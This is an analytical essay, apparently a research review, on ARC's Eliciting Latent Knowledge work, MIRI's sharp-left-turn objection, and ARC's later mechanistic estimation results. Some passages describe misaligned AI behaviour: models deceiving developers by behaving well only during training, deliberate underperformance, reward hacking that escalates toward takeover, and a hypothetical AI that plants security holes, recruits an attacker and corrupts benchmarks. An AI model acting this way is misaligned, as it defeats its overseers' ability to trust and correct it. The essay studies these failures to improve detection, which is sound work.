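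Christiano also wanted to know what the AI would be computing when the reporter failed. If the AI's reasoning still matches reality in unfamiliar situations, something must explain why, and one can ask whether the same explanation applies to the reporter. ARC asked this about several kinds of reasoning that might work far outside training, including a causal model that continues to hold, longer chains of valid deduction, and trial-and-error learning after deployment. Christiano saw no fatal problem in any of these cases.

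A causal model shows how this could work. Suppose the vault's predictor has learned that a camera goes dark when somebody cuts its power cable. It can apply this in a building it has never seen, because cameras there need power too. A reporter that reads the predictor's variable for "the cable is cut" will still be accurate there for the same reason. But this works only for concepts the reporter can already translate. If the predictor forms a new concept after training, such as topology in Soares's story, the reporter has no rule for translating it. Christiano's example of trial-and-error learning comes closer to this problem, but his comment doesn't describe how a reporter would deal with it.

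Christiano anticipated the response that ARC's examples were too easy because people can understand the reasoning in them. He said researchers can take a fact about good reasoning that people discovered by luck and ask whether an alignment method would still work if nobody had discovered it. Or they can suppose the AI relies on a fact about mathematics or the causal structure of the world that no human knows. ARC had earlier described a similar case, in which a camera is corrupted through an unknown fact about transistors. Most of ARC's proposals did not require people to understand why the AI's reasoning worked. A penalty on computation time, for example, applies equally whether or not people can follow the reasoning, so Christiano saw no reason to expect the proposals to fail suddenly when people could no longer understand it.

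### A reporter that keeps up

Soares argued that if the reporter does keep up, it can decode the workings of an alien mind, probably a large and untidy one. Decoding such a mind takes a lot of capability, which people may first obtain from systems that have already taken a sharp left turn. If the reporter takes the turn together with the AI, developers have to find a way to keep the reporter accurate and willing to accept correction throughout. This returns them to the problem of directing a highly capable system at a goal, which in this case is truth.

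Soares had already criticised a separate proposal for truthful AI on these grounds. The main author of that paper's alignment appendix replied that the paper had never claimed to avoid the difficulty. Its authors expected work on truthfulness to meet many of the problems alignment researchers had already identified. So if ELK turns into the truthful AI proposal, that proposal's supporters would agree that much of the hard problem remains.

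Christiano denied that it does. In his view, the reporter is not another AI that studies the predictor from outside and tries to interpret it. He asked Soares to describe a kind of thinking for which the reporter would need its own general intelligence.

A chess program illustrates the distinction. It may examine millions of positions before choosing a move, but anyone who knows where it stores the board can see whether it still has its queen, even without being good at chess. ARC's Game of Life example shows that a translator may have to be very large if the predictor represents the world in great detail, but even then it can be a fixed procedure with no aims. A problem would arise if the reporter had to plan or reason for itself to recover an answer, because the predictor had not yet worked it out or had spread it across too many calculations. Soares gave no example of a narrow question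 that would require this, and Christiano had no proof that none would.

Soares concluded that ELK's supporters implicitly assume that most capability gains come from "the slow grind of gradient descent". He thought that without this assumption, little of the plan would remain. Developers could train the AI on cases where it knew, before the left turn, that it was departing from the intended goal. After the turn, they could only hope that this training generalised well or that the AI did not fight back, which he thought amounted to assuming the hard problem away.

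That is a fair criticism of the plan Soares described, in which the adversary can correct the AI only through gradients. It is less fair to ARC, which had considered other sources of capability before he raised them. But ARC had not solved the problems those sources posed. Christiano mostly gave reasons to think that each problem resembled that of aligning gradient descent, which ARC had not solved either. He thought it sensible to begin with gradient descent because its problems were the most likely to occur and nobody had shown that the others were harder. ARC had therefore postponed Soares's problem, expecting a solution for gradient descent to carry over.

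### Outer alignment and the sharp left turn

The ARC researcher who corrected Soares on deception also told him that ARC did not intend ELK to address the sharp left turn. ELK was part of outer alignment, which means choosing a training objective that rewards what people want. The sharp left turn seemed to belong mainly to inner alignment, which means ensuring that the trained system pursues that objective rather than another goal that happened to score well.

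ARC's own descriptions of ELK support this. In the vault example, Christiano and colleagues described how searching for plans that look good could end in disaster even if the predictor had no goals of its own. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* gives a similar account using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge an AI's actions and training favours the ones they approve of. If the people know everything the model knows, this method doesn't need ELK. If the model understands something they don't, ARC hopes to elicit the key information about an action's consequences so that people can judge the action properly.

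The ARC researcher thought this problem would be serious even without a sharp left turn. Developers knew how to train powerful AIs only by rewarding them for things that imply disempowering people, which would lead to catastrophe even if capabilities grew smoothly with each step of gradient descent. The researcher also doubted that anyone could study the left turn without knowing the training objective. A good objective would probably have to depend on what was happening inside the model, and the details would affect whether the model's goals generalised along with its abilities.

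Another ARC researcher partly disagreed, and thought the left turn mattered to ELK if it stopped a system from generalising from questions people can answer to questions they can't. This researcher suspected that Soares would be pessimistic about ELK even if developers did not have to fear a sudden, irreversible failure. It would help to know whether Soares and Yudkowsky still expected disaster if no single mistake by an AI could do much harm. In that case developers could correct mistakes by further training, and the remaining difficulty would be recognising them. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had given ARC a clear answer.

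If ELK is only a tool for outer alignment, it can't answer Soares's first objection on its own. Christiano expects a self-improving AI to stay aligned because it already wants to. A reporter that gives true answers about the vault would help people choose what to reward, but it would not show that the AI had adopted the goal they were rewarding. Soares said that a solution to the left turn was necessary but not sufficient, and he commended people for working on other real problems. If the first ARC researcher is right, ELK is one of those other problems, and Soares disagrees with ARC less than his post suggests.

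Four months later, ARC's proposal for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) made this division less clear, because it was also meant to address a problem of inner alignment. ARC hoped the same detector would catch both a tampered camera and a model that had behaved well in training only to deceive its developers.

MAD also handles new abilities differently. Suppose that after the left turn an AI produces its outputs by a method that did not exist during training. Developers can explain all of the training behaviour without that method. Their explanation would not cover the new outputs, so ARC's detector would flag all of them, and no one would have to translate the AI's new concepts. This could give developers a useful alarm. But the detector would also reject everything valuable that the AI did with its new abilities, so developers would know to stop but not how to continue safely.

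Internal search makes this less certain. If the AI already searched for ideas during training, an explanation might refer to the search in general or only to the ideas it had found so far. The first might cover a dangerous new idea, while the second would exclude even a harmless one. ARC would have to specify which explanations count, but by 2026 it had largely set MAD aside.

ARC's current plan, to estimate a model's behaviour from its structure, also differs from what Soares criticised. Someone asked what a mechanistic explanation of a chess program would reveal if the program sometimes chose not to play well. ARC answered that people could use the explanation to estimate the program's chance of winning a particular game, and that the estimate would be lower in games where it wasn't trying. They would not learn from the explanation that the program was "not trying". Likewise, an estimator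 would not identify a takeover attempt as such, but the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should rise sharply when the attempt began.

This avoids part of the second objection, because people can ask about what they would observe without translating the model's concepts. ARC acknowledged that the method could miss a takeover that investigators would never notice. Developers would then need to ask what caused their observations, as they do with the diamond and the camera. Soares's first objection still applies, because an explanation of a network's parameters may become inadequate if the system's most important abilities later come from elsewhere.

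Christiano's hopes for the current agenda include inner alignment. When he returned to ARC in August 2026, he gave the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. Developers who understood why the model's answers were accurate in training could predict that the answers would become less accurate afterwards. One reader asked whether ARC now had a possible solution to inner alignment but not to outer alignment. This is almost the reverse of how the ARC researcher had described ELK in 2022.

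### Yudkowsky's verdict, and MIRI since 2022

In 2018 Yudkowsky criticised Christiano's earlier scheme for building a strong AI out of many copies of a weaker, trusted one, because he doubted the combination would keep the good qualities of its parts. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, a month before the ELK report, he said Christiano was trying to have real foundational ideas and that "they're all wrong". But he also considered Christiano one of the few people trying to have such ideas, and thought something might go right if there were ten more like him.

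In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes" had no chance of working in real life before DeepMind destroyed the world. He admitted in the same passage that MIRI had not solved alignment either. His remark is about time as well as the quality of the ideas. He gave no separate argument against ELK.

Yudkowsky explained why he discounts hopeful estimates so heavily. In a complicated and untested field, he wrote, an idea that at first seems to have a 40% chance of working has no chance in practice. Even a plan that seemed certain to work, including to him, might have only a 50% chance. By this rule, Christiano's guess of a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of failure would be worth almost nothing. Yudkowsky compared alignment to building rocket prototypes and to computer security, where things go wrong in ways nobody planned for. The comparison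 supports some discount, but it doesn't show how large the discount should be or that it should apply equally to every approach.

Another MIRI researcher was more hopeful about trying to understand networks. The researcher wrote in 2022 that the biggest obstacle to alignment seemed to be that current methods produce models that are very hard to understand, and that most of the important work seemed to lie in interpreting those models or finding techniques that produce clearer ones. In 2026, Christiano similarly traced the alignment problem to the incomprehensibility of neural networks. The MIRI researcher was recommending a general direction, though, not assessing ARC's version of it.

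MIRI does not appear to have published any detailed assessment of ARC's research between 2023 and 2026, or any response to Christiano's return. Soares's verdict predates ARC's first paper on heuristic arguments, the matching sampling principle and the plan to record a network's structure while it trains. It is therefore not MIRI's judgement of the current agenda, though some of his reasons still apply.

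### Where new abilities had come from by 2026

Soares's argument depends on where an AI's abilities come from, and by 2026 there was more evidence about this. By then, models reasoned at length before answering, could keep notes from earlier work, and helped with research on their successors. Each of these can make a system more capable, but they pose different problems for anyone trying to keep a reporter up to date.

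| Source of the ability | Where the system keeps it | Can developers update the reporter before the AI uses it? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning about a problem | Working text and temporary activity in the network | Only if they update it during the reasoning, or it already covers what the reasoning produces |
| Notes from earlier tasks | Files outside the network | Yes, if they pause to check how the notes change the AI's behaviour |
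| Research on better training methods | The parameters of a new network | Yes, if they control the new training run |

A modest version of Soares's premise is therefore true. A model can often solve a harder problem with the same parameters if it has longer to think, and gradient descent did not directly supply the solution. But developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason well, so gradient descent still influences how a model uses the extra time. Soares needs the stronger claim that an AI will make most of its dangerous gains through processes that its training does not keep aligned, and longer reasoning alone doesn't establish that.

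Research by AIs is easier for ARC to handle than it may appear. If an AI discovers a better training method and people use that method to train another network by gradient descent, they can train a new reporter from scratch. If the AI invents something that doesn't use gradient descent, they are in the situation described by the last of Christiano's four examples.

A reader of Christiano's August 2026 announcement asked whether ARC's agenda would extend to AIs whose parameters keep changing as they learn after deployment. Such systems would be closer to what Soares had in mind, because the network making the decisions would no longer be the one developers had explained.

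Christiano thought that events had broadly followed his expectations. In 2016 he had suggested that a large neural network might reproduce fast human thinking, and that developers could add short- and long-term memory and train the whole system with a form of reinforcement learning. Rereading this in 2026, he considered it a good description of current AI. He suspected that the remaining changes before broadly superhuman AI would be, if anything, smaller than those of the previous ten years. His assessment counts somewhat against a sudden transition to an unfamiliar kind of system. But Christiano is a party to the dispute, and Soares would expect AI to look familiar until the transition began.

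The order in which abilities appear also matters. One reader of Soares's post suggested that developers would have more influence over an AI's goals if it began to reason about consequences while gradient descent was still producing most of its gains. This seemed to have happened by 2026. Christiano described current AI systems as fully aware that developers are evaluating them, and developers were still improving these systems by gradient descent. This order is more favourable because training can still affect how a system pursues its goals after it has begun to plan.

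But a system that knows about its training can also behave well just to avoid a penalty. Christiano thought that evidence from the past few years made this failure look more likely. He wrote that nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face for reward and one that would try to take over the US government. He gave a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods would break down before broadly superhuman AI, and the failures he described do not require a sharp left turn.

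## Must a difficulty be concrete before it can guide research?

Christiano began his reply to Soares with research method, which he thought was more central to their disagreement than anything about ELK. Soares trusted a rough sense of what the hard part of alignment is, and Christiano took him to be recommending that people think about the hard part until they were less confused. Christiano objected that this sense had hardly been tested against reality or formal reasoning, and he guessed that it was too imprecise for anyone to use in deciding what to work on.

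His own rule was to find the hardest difficulty he could describe concretely, try to solve it, and then look for the next one. He accepted that nobody can foresee every problem and that solving one may leave most of the work undone. But he thought researchers should not become too pessimistic about an approach until they can see fairly precisely where it gets stuck.

Christiano had spent a long time around MIRI and suspected that he understood Soares and Yudkowsky better than almost anyone outside it, but he couldn't tell whether Soares had worked through examples in private. He suspected that Soares thought he had already been concrete enough, and said this might be their most serious disagreement.

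### What counts as concrete

Christiano used "concrete" to describe someone who can give several examples of a difficulty, explain why each one defeats a particular approach, and say where in a plan it will appear. They will also revise their view if they turn out to be wrong. He did not mean that the difficulty had to be formalised.

Christiano's 2021 essay *My research methodology* shows how he fills in a vague story with details, each of which could reveal that the story contradicts itself. The story might start as "the AI tampers with its evidence to get a higher score". Christiano then supposes that developers are training the AI to design a computing cluster. The AI changes some configuration files in a way that creates a security hole nobody understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. Finally, it corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's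 performance.

Christiano compared this to computer scientists testing an algorithm that runs on networks of points and links. They might ask whether it would be slow on a network made of two dense clusters with only two links between them. They could write out such a network in full, which nobody can do for the whole world. He admitted that this gives their intuitions a firmer basis than his, but he considered it mostly a difference of degree.

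### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who was not at MIRI, argued the opposing case in the same discussion. In a summary he called uncharitable, he said Christiano was assuming that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem is not the hard part. If it is the hard part, a researcher who works only on what they can already describe will fail. Their progress might help a little with the rest of the problem, but perhaps too slowly for them ever to solve it.

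Wentworth also thought Christiano was ignoring useful evidence. Researchers who examine many strategies soon notice similar bottlenecks. He wanted them to work out what the bottlenecks have in common and, even before they can define it, to dismiss most strategies that do not address it. Someone who concentrates on one failure of one strategy may describe it too narrowly to learn anything about other strategies. He compared Christiano to a person who says we have no idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a phase-3 trial produces a statistically significant result.

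The vaccine example is persuasive because people know how the earlier vaccine performed. Their evidence about the new one is informal, but it comes from a great many cases. Christiano replied that no such cases support the sharp left turn. He would have agreed with Wentworth if researchers had examined a range of plausible approaches, found that they all failed, and introduced the sharp left turn to describe what the failures had in common. But he said existing approaches failed for more basic reasons, such as deceptive models or people who are too easy to manipulate. He knew of no approach that had overcome those problems and then failed for some vaguer reason. He argued that if there were a real pattern, one should be able to show it in a particular case.

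This is a good reply about the sharp left turn, but it doesn't refute Wentworth's general claim. Christiano looks for patterns too. When he has several stories of failure and no new algorithm to try, he attempts to combine them into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible. He and Wentworth disagree about how many worked examples a researcher needs before trusting a pattern enough to reject other people's proposals.

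Christiano considered two things that Wentworth might mean. If Wentworth meant that ARC's difficulties were symptoms of a deeper one, Christiano saw no conflict, because studying the simplest confusing example is a standard way to learn about a deep problem. If Wentworth meant that they were distractions from a worse difficulty later in the plan, Christiano's method could be flawed. But that would require a good argument that plans will fail, which nobody could turn into a concrete story of failure, and Christiano had not seen one.

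A case from Christiano's own work gives Wentworth some support. In about 2016, people pointed out that iterated amplification, Christiano's earlier scheme for combining copies of a weaker AI, would struggle to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them, because nobody could supply the missing language however the task was divided. Christiano later objected to the scheme on more general grounds, saying that a model may learn things through a search too large to break into pieces for assistants. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah asked what had changed, since he thought this was essentially the old objection stated more clearly.

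Christiano answered that he had probably always had a story of how the scheme could fail, but until mid-2017 he thought it might work without too many big changes. He knew about the translation example and hoped the necessary learning could take place inside the scheme. So he had a concrete example for some time without recognising how general the problem was.

### Unknown unknowns and the cryptographer

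Wentworth added that Christiano's rule would systematically produce strategies that ignore unknown unknowns, and called it "the exact opposite of security mindset".

The term "security mindset" comes from computer security. The post *security mindset* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier on SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's first thought was to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. Finding flaws like this is only part of the skill. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, a security professional named Coral calls the easier part "ordinary paranoia", which includes imagining what an adversary might try. She warns that people who have only this part can overestimate their own safety.

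Abram Demski, then at MIRI, described the rest in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* as the ability to construct a positive argument for safety. The argument should state its assumptions, use as few as possible, and make each one as plausible as possible. For example, a company that fears thieves can keep adding guards around its password file, or it can store only a scrambled form of each password, which is easy to check but very hard to reverse. Storing scrambled passwords makes the company rely less on the assumption that nobody will ever reach the file.

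Christiano answered Wentworth with an analogy. A cryptographer notices that a system for sending secret messages is vulnerable to a man-in-the-middle attack. Alice asks for Bob's public key, which anyone can use to lock a message so that only Bob can open it. An attacker intercepts the request and sends Alice his own key, reads her message, locks it again with Bob's real key and passes it on. The cryptographer wants a better way to distribute keys, so that Alice can check whose key she has. A sceptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that someone with a true security mindset would not be working on known attacks. Christiano said the sceptic's objection was not remotely a fair summary of Wentworth's view, but he used the analogy to argue that people who are good at security spend most of their time on concrete risks.

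He is probably right about how they spend their time, but the analogy makes alignment look easier than it may be. The cryptographer can release an imperfect system, see how attackers break it, and repair it. Soares and Yudkowsky do not expect developers to get that chance with a superhuman AI. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to MIRI's dialogue, Coral says an ordinary paranoid building a simple system can look up the usual defences and use software that others have checked. She worries much more about a system so new that its builders must invent their own best practices.

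Another commenter added a third character to the analogy, an engineer building a quantum computer for the US National Security Agency. Many public-key systems assume that nobody can factor very large numbers in a reasonable time, and a large enough quantum computer could. Better key distribution would not help, because the flaw is in an assumption that the cryptographer and the attacker both took for granted. But since Peter Shor published a quantum factoring algorithm in 1994, this too has been a concrete story, and cryptographers have been able to design replacements. Before then, a sceptic who warned of unknown unknowns would have been right but given cryptographers little to work on. The most useful response would have been to list the assumptions each system relied on.

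The history of cryptography gives some support to both Christiano and Wentworth. According to *My research methodology*, early cryptographers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and these stories gradually became definitions such as semantic security. Roughly, encryption is semantically secure if seeing the encrypted message does not help any efficient attacker work out anything about its contents. Cryptographers reached this definition by starting from concrete stories, as Christiano does, but it protects people because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of, which is what Wentworth wanted.

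Christiano had allowed for this step. A commenter on his essay described security mindset as requiring an argument, from concrete and very likely premises, that a scheme will not fail. Christiano regarded this as the same method with a later stopping point. After searching for a while without finding a story of how a scheme fails, a researcher can ask why such stories seem impossible and try to prove that there are none. ARC never reached that stage with ELK because it kept finding such stories.

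### Deconfusion

MIRI's fullest defence of working on problems nobody can yet state is *2018 update our new research directions* (Soares, 2018), which several of its staff helped write. Soares defined deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that MIRI could not yet name the alignment problem precisely.

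Soares gave an example of something he could not state. Some alignment difficulties seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, which a Go program does not do, but it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world means. Ancient people did it without knowing that the world obeys physical equations, and they were badly mistaken in believing that forests were full of spirits. Soares could not say why their ideas count as a picture of reality and a Go board does not. He suspected that the question was confused.

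Soares cited Michael Faraday to show that intuition can come long before formal theory. Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena but could pass on his understanding only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed that understanding in a few equations. Faraday's knowledge was valuable without being formal, but it was already concrete in Christiano's sense because his notes recorded one experiment after another. MIRI could offer much less concrete knowledge of this kind about the sharp left turn.

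Soares's example of infinity supports him better. If 8 + ∞ = ∞, then subtracting ∞ from both sides gives 8 = 0. Any mathematician in 1700 could have seen that something was wrong, but mathematicians did not have a coherent theory of infinite quantities until Georg Cantor's work in the late nineteenth century. People can therefore have a concrete example of a failure long before anyone understands its cause.

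MIRI's own results were mixed. Logical induction replaced a long list of desired properties with a single criterion. The research directions that Soares announced in 2018 did less well. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon" and that some at MIRI hoped it might make it possible to attack every basic alignment problem. He admitted that outsiders would have to judge its progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Two years later he said it had largely failed. This shows how difficult it is for researchers to tell whether work guided by their sense of the hard part is succeeding, though it doesn't show that Soares's sense of it was wrong.

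### Ngo's suggestion

Richard Ngo suggested that Christiano wants concrete problems from Soares and Yudkowsky, while they want concrete solutions from him, and that each side complains of not getting what it wants. There is some evidence for this in the response to *My research methodology*, where one critic complained that nobody could describe a scheme that avoids catastrophic misalignment in enough detail for an ordinary machine learning engineer to outline the code.

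Christiano thought the contrast was sometimes real but did not fit this case. ARC was writing down specific algorithms for ELK as well as looking for examples that defeated them. He thought Soares and Yudkowsky were vague about both problems and solutions. He expected them to say that he was concrete only about the parts that don't matter and pushed all the difficulty into the parts he left vague.

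Wentworth accepted that one side looks for problems and the other for solutions, and thought this could explain why one is too hopeful and the other too gloomy, but he rejected a further symmetry between them. Ngo had warned that someone following Wentworth's advice could spend forever trying to define a part of the problem that does not exist. Wentworth replied that such a person would probably see no pattern in the first place, and that if they did imagine one, they would have many chances to notice the mistake while formalising it. He said his method used strictly more evidence than Christiano's and was therefore simply better.

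But extra evidence improves a decision only if people give it the right weight. Wentworth would use an undefined bottleneck to dismiss most strategies, so a mistaken intuition could lead the field to discard many good ideas before anybody found the mistake. Ngo similarly said that people get lost in abstractions very easily and should look for examples even when they feel sure they are not lost.

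In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski tried to combine the two styles, while warning readers not to apply his description too literally to Christiano or MIRI. As in ARC's work, a builder proposes plans and a breaker looks for counterexamples. When words such as "optimization", "agent" or "values" keep coming up and nobody can define them well enough to judge a plan, researchers try to clarify them. This gives the work on definitions a purpose and Christiano a reason to do some of it. A commenter objected that the game can push people towards contorted plans that guard against speculative dangers. For example, an AI rewarded for approaching diamonds might learn to value diamonds or whatever its training process rewards. The commenter wanted to find out which conditions lead to which result, rather than reject the training method because the second is possible. Demski answered that the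 builder is free to make that argument.

### From stories to conjectures

ARC has since moved towards mathematical statements such as the computational no-coincidence conjecture and the matching sampling principle. It got there after the human simulator had been a counterexample to one proposal after another, and ARC asked what it means for a network to do something for a particular reason. Wentworth recommended this sort of generalisation from repeated failures, but ARC reached it by working on failure stories it could already tell, which seems to answer him.

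But Wentworth had asked for a statement of the problem that was faithful as well as concrete, and ARC's experience mostly illustrates his objection. The no-coincidence conjecture could be true for unsatisfying reasons, and ARC has no precise conjecture for mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of its programme closest to the problem of the tampered camera.

Christiano never claimed that precision would come early, and pointed out in 2021 that very few people had tried his approach. ARC was right to start with a problem it could state precisely if it finds estimators that match sampling on trained networks and these make it clear how to define tampering. But it could find them and still be unable to say when a camera shows a diamond for the usual reason. It would then have solved a precise problem without solving the original one, which is where Wentworth said the difficulty was.

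## Can explanations be found, and trusted under training?

In August 2026 Christiano described two bets behind ARC's plan. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, which he considered much riskier, is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. If so, a search similar to gradient descent should be able to explain any network that gradient descent can produce. ARC's best evidence so far comes from untrained networks.

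### Random networks

ARC's main result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. The usual function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The paper's algorithm is given the network's random weights and has to estimate its average output when the inputs are independent draws from a bell curve.

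The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. ARC's algorithm never runs the network. It describes the values in each layer by their cumulants and calculates from the weights what the cumulants of the next layer should be. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second-order cumulant of two variables is their covariance. Higher cumulants are defined so that the average of a product is a sum over every way of dividing the variables into groups:

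E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X,Y)

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y,Z) + κ(Y)κ(X,Z) + κ(Z)κ(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z)

The last term, κ(X,Y,Z), is what the means and covariances leave unexplained. For jointly normal variables, all cumulants of third order and higher are 0.

Suppose the squares of the weights into a first-layer neuron add up to 2. The weighted sum of its inputs then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2, and the mean after ReLU is exactly √2/√(2π), or about 0.564. The second layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow a bell curve and are slightly correlated. An algorithm that tracks only means and covariances ignores the departure from a bell curve. Third-order cumulants correct for part of it, but a layer of n neurons has roughly n³ of them.

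ARC proved that for networks of fixed depth and width n, the best version of its algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so the algorithm's advantage grows with width. The proof assumes ε is small and the fixed function is a polynomial. It also averages the error over random weights, so the algorithm could still be badly wrong about a particular network.

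In experiments on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, ARC compared its estimates with averages over about 17 billion runs. On networks with two hidden layers, its best versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling that used the same number of arithmetic operations. With four layers, they had about 10 to 100 times less. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. ARC compared the methods by operations rather than running time, and its current code spends most of its time on minor operations that optimised code might speed up.

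The results for rare events matter more for safety. ARC changed the last function in a four-layer network so that it returned 1 if a neuron's total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output the probability of exceeding 3. With about as many operations as ARC's method used, sampling could run the network 5,695 times. When the true probability was about two in a million, sampling would typically be wrong by ten times that probability, while ARC's method was typically wrong by less than 30% of it.

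### A contest over deeper networks

ARC's researchers conjecture that the error of their method is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width of the network, and K is the highest order of cumulant the method tracks. If n is 256 and K is 3, going from four hidden layers to 32 makes this bound 512 times larger, because L/n rises from 1/64 to 1/8.

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest for better algorithms to estimate the mean of each neuron in the last layer of a random network. Entrants submit a program that reads the network's weights and produces the estimates. Any method is allowed, including sampling, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* said that ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. AIcrowd multiplies the program's squared error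 by the share of the computing budget it uses, counting any share below half as half, and the lowest score wins.

The Phase 1 networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's unofficial survey, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. Small errors in the estimated means stay the same size as they pass through a layer, so they accumulate over all 32.

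The successful published entries combined sampling with some analysis of the network. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so only the direction of the input needs testing. Two teams independently replaced random directions with the same 66,048 evenly spread ones. Another team calculated which neurons would almost always be on or off, and used samples for the rest. These methods use the network's structure, but they still depend on untested inputs resembling tested ones, an assumption that ARC's definition of "mechanistic" rules out.

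One participant found that multiplying the output of the second-order method by 0.9921 reduced its error about threefold. At this depth, the corrected method was as accurate as the full third-order method and used 1/500 of the computation. Nobody has derived the number. By ARC's principle there should be a reason for it, but the correction works without anyone knowing the reason.

Phase 1 does not refute the matching sampling principle (MSP). The MSP is a claim that a good mechanistic estimator exists, which could be true even if no entrant found one in a summer. The teams at the top of the leaderboard also published nothing about their methods. But ARC had expected mechanistic methods to perform best, and the published entries provided no evidence of this on deep networks.

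For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make methods like ARC's more competitive. At least one team built its Phase 2 entry on the third-order method. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, is again 1/64, as in the four-layer networks where ARC's method had done well, so a good result for cumulants in this phase would be little evidence of how they perform on networks that are deep for their width.

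### Random products and a failed shortcut

ARC has also estimated quantities that have nothing to do with neural networks. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, cover problems in which the answer is the average of a product. One is to estimate what share of all true-or-false assignments satisfies a random logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and an assignment has to satisfy all of them. It satisfies a clause of three variables with probability 7/8, so for 20 clauses the presumption of independence gives

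(7/8)²⁰ ≈ 6.9%

Clauses that share variables are not independent. If two clauses both contain A, a random assignment satisfies both with probability 25/32 instead of 49/64. If one contains A and the other "not A", the probability is 3/4. A better estimate has to account for many such overlaps at once.

Like the random MLPs, these problems have no learned parameters, so there is nothing for an explanation to describe. They show that mechanistic estimation works in several settings, but not that anyone can explain what a network has learned from training.

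ARC tried to use such problems to avoid a difficulty with the MSP, which is that nobody has formally defined "mechanistic". With m samples, the expected squared error of sampling is v/m, where v is the variance of a single sample. Adding up the errors for every number of samples gives

v(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, by enough to make the corresponding total finite. If so, researchers could search for estimators with a finite total, which is a purely formal property, and hope that the ones they found were mechanistic.

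The conjecture is very probably false. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture just as ARC was about to publish its paper. ARC checked the counterexample with the proof-verification program Lean. There was already reason to doubt the shortcut, because methods that sample at evenly spread points often have a finite total without being mechanistic.

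Hilton and colleagues call this only a small negative update about the MSP, which the counterexample does not contradict. That seems right, because the MSP requires estimators only to match sampling. But ARC still has no formal substitute for its central undefined term. The work took about a person-year, and ARC considers it a strategic mistake, partly because ARC could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a problem. ARC has since moved effort towards conceptual work, writing, and preparing to use more capable AI.

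### From random weights to trained ones

Before training, a network's weights are independent, so an estimator that presumes independence is usually right. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights together until the network does something a random network almost never would. An estimator that still presumes independence will fail to account for what the network has learned.

Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case. The inductive step is to take an estimator that works for a network and update it after each step of training. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder, and has said that good estimates for trained networks are hard to get "even for tiny models".

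In November 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported progress towards matching sampling on trained networks with two layers. Before that, it studied small networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and tried to explain why they did well and to calculate their accuracy without running them. A task like this is convenient because the right answers follow from a rule, so every fact about the network's accuracy is a mathematical fact.

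ARC has also used its estimates for training. In one experiment, it trained a network eight neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide, both with four hidden layers. ARC estimated the smaller network's average error from the weights of both networks, without testing it on examples, and used gradient descent to reduce the estimate. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. ARC suggests this may be because its guarantees apply only to random weights, and the smaller network's weights were no longer random once training began.

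Fischer and colleagues trained on such estimates before ARC did, in 2022, using means and covariances with small networks and tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. ARC's paper goes further mainly by using higher cumulants and analysing random networks, so it does not advance the main question about trained networks.

Work outside ARC gives some reason to hope that trained networks have structure that is easier to find. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that people can now understand most neurons in very large language models. In preliminary checks of one model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neuron directions he examined had one main function. thezvi considers the work important but thinks some readers exaggerated it. Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, much of ARC's task would remain, because ARC needs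 to calculate how often all the neurons together produce a catastrophe.

### Matolcsi's obstacles

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its agenda. In a series of posts in 2025, he compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with some researchers laying bricks in Liverpool and others laying the road in New York. The first group studied tiny networks, while the second discussed how to use explanations that nobody yet knew how to write.

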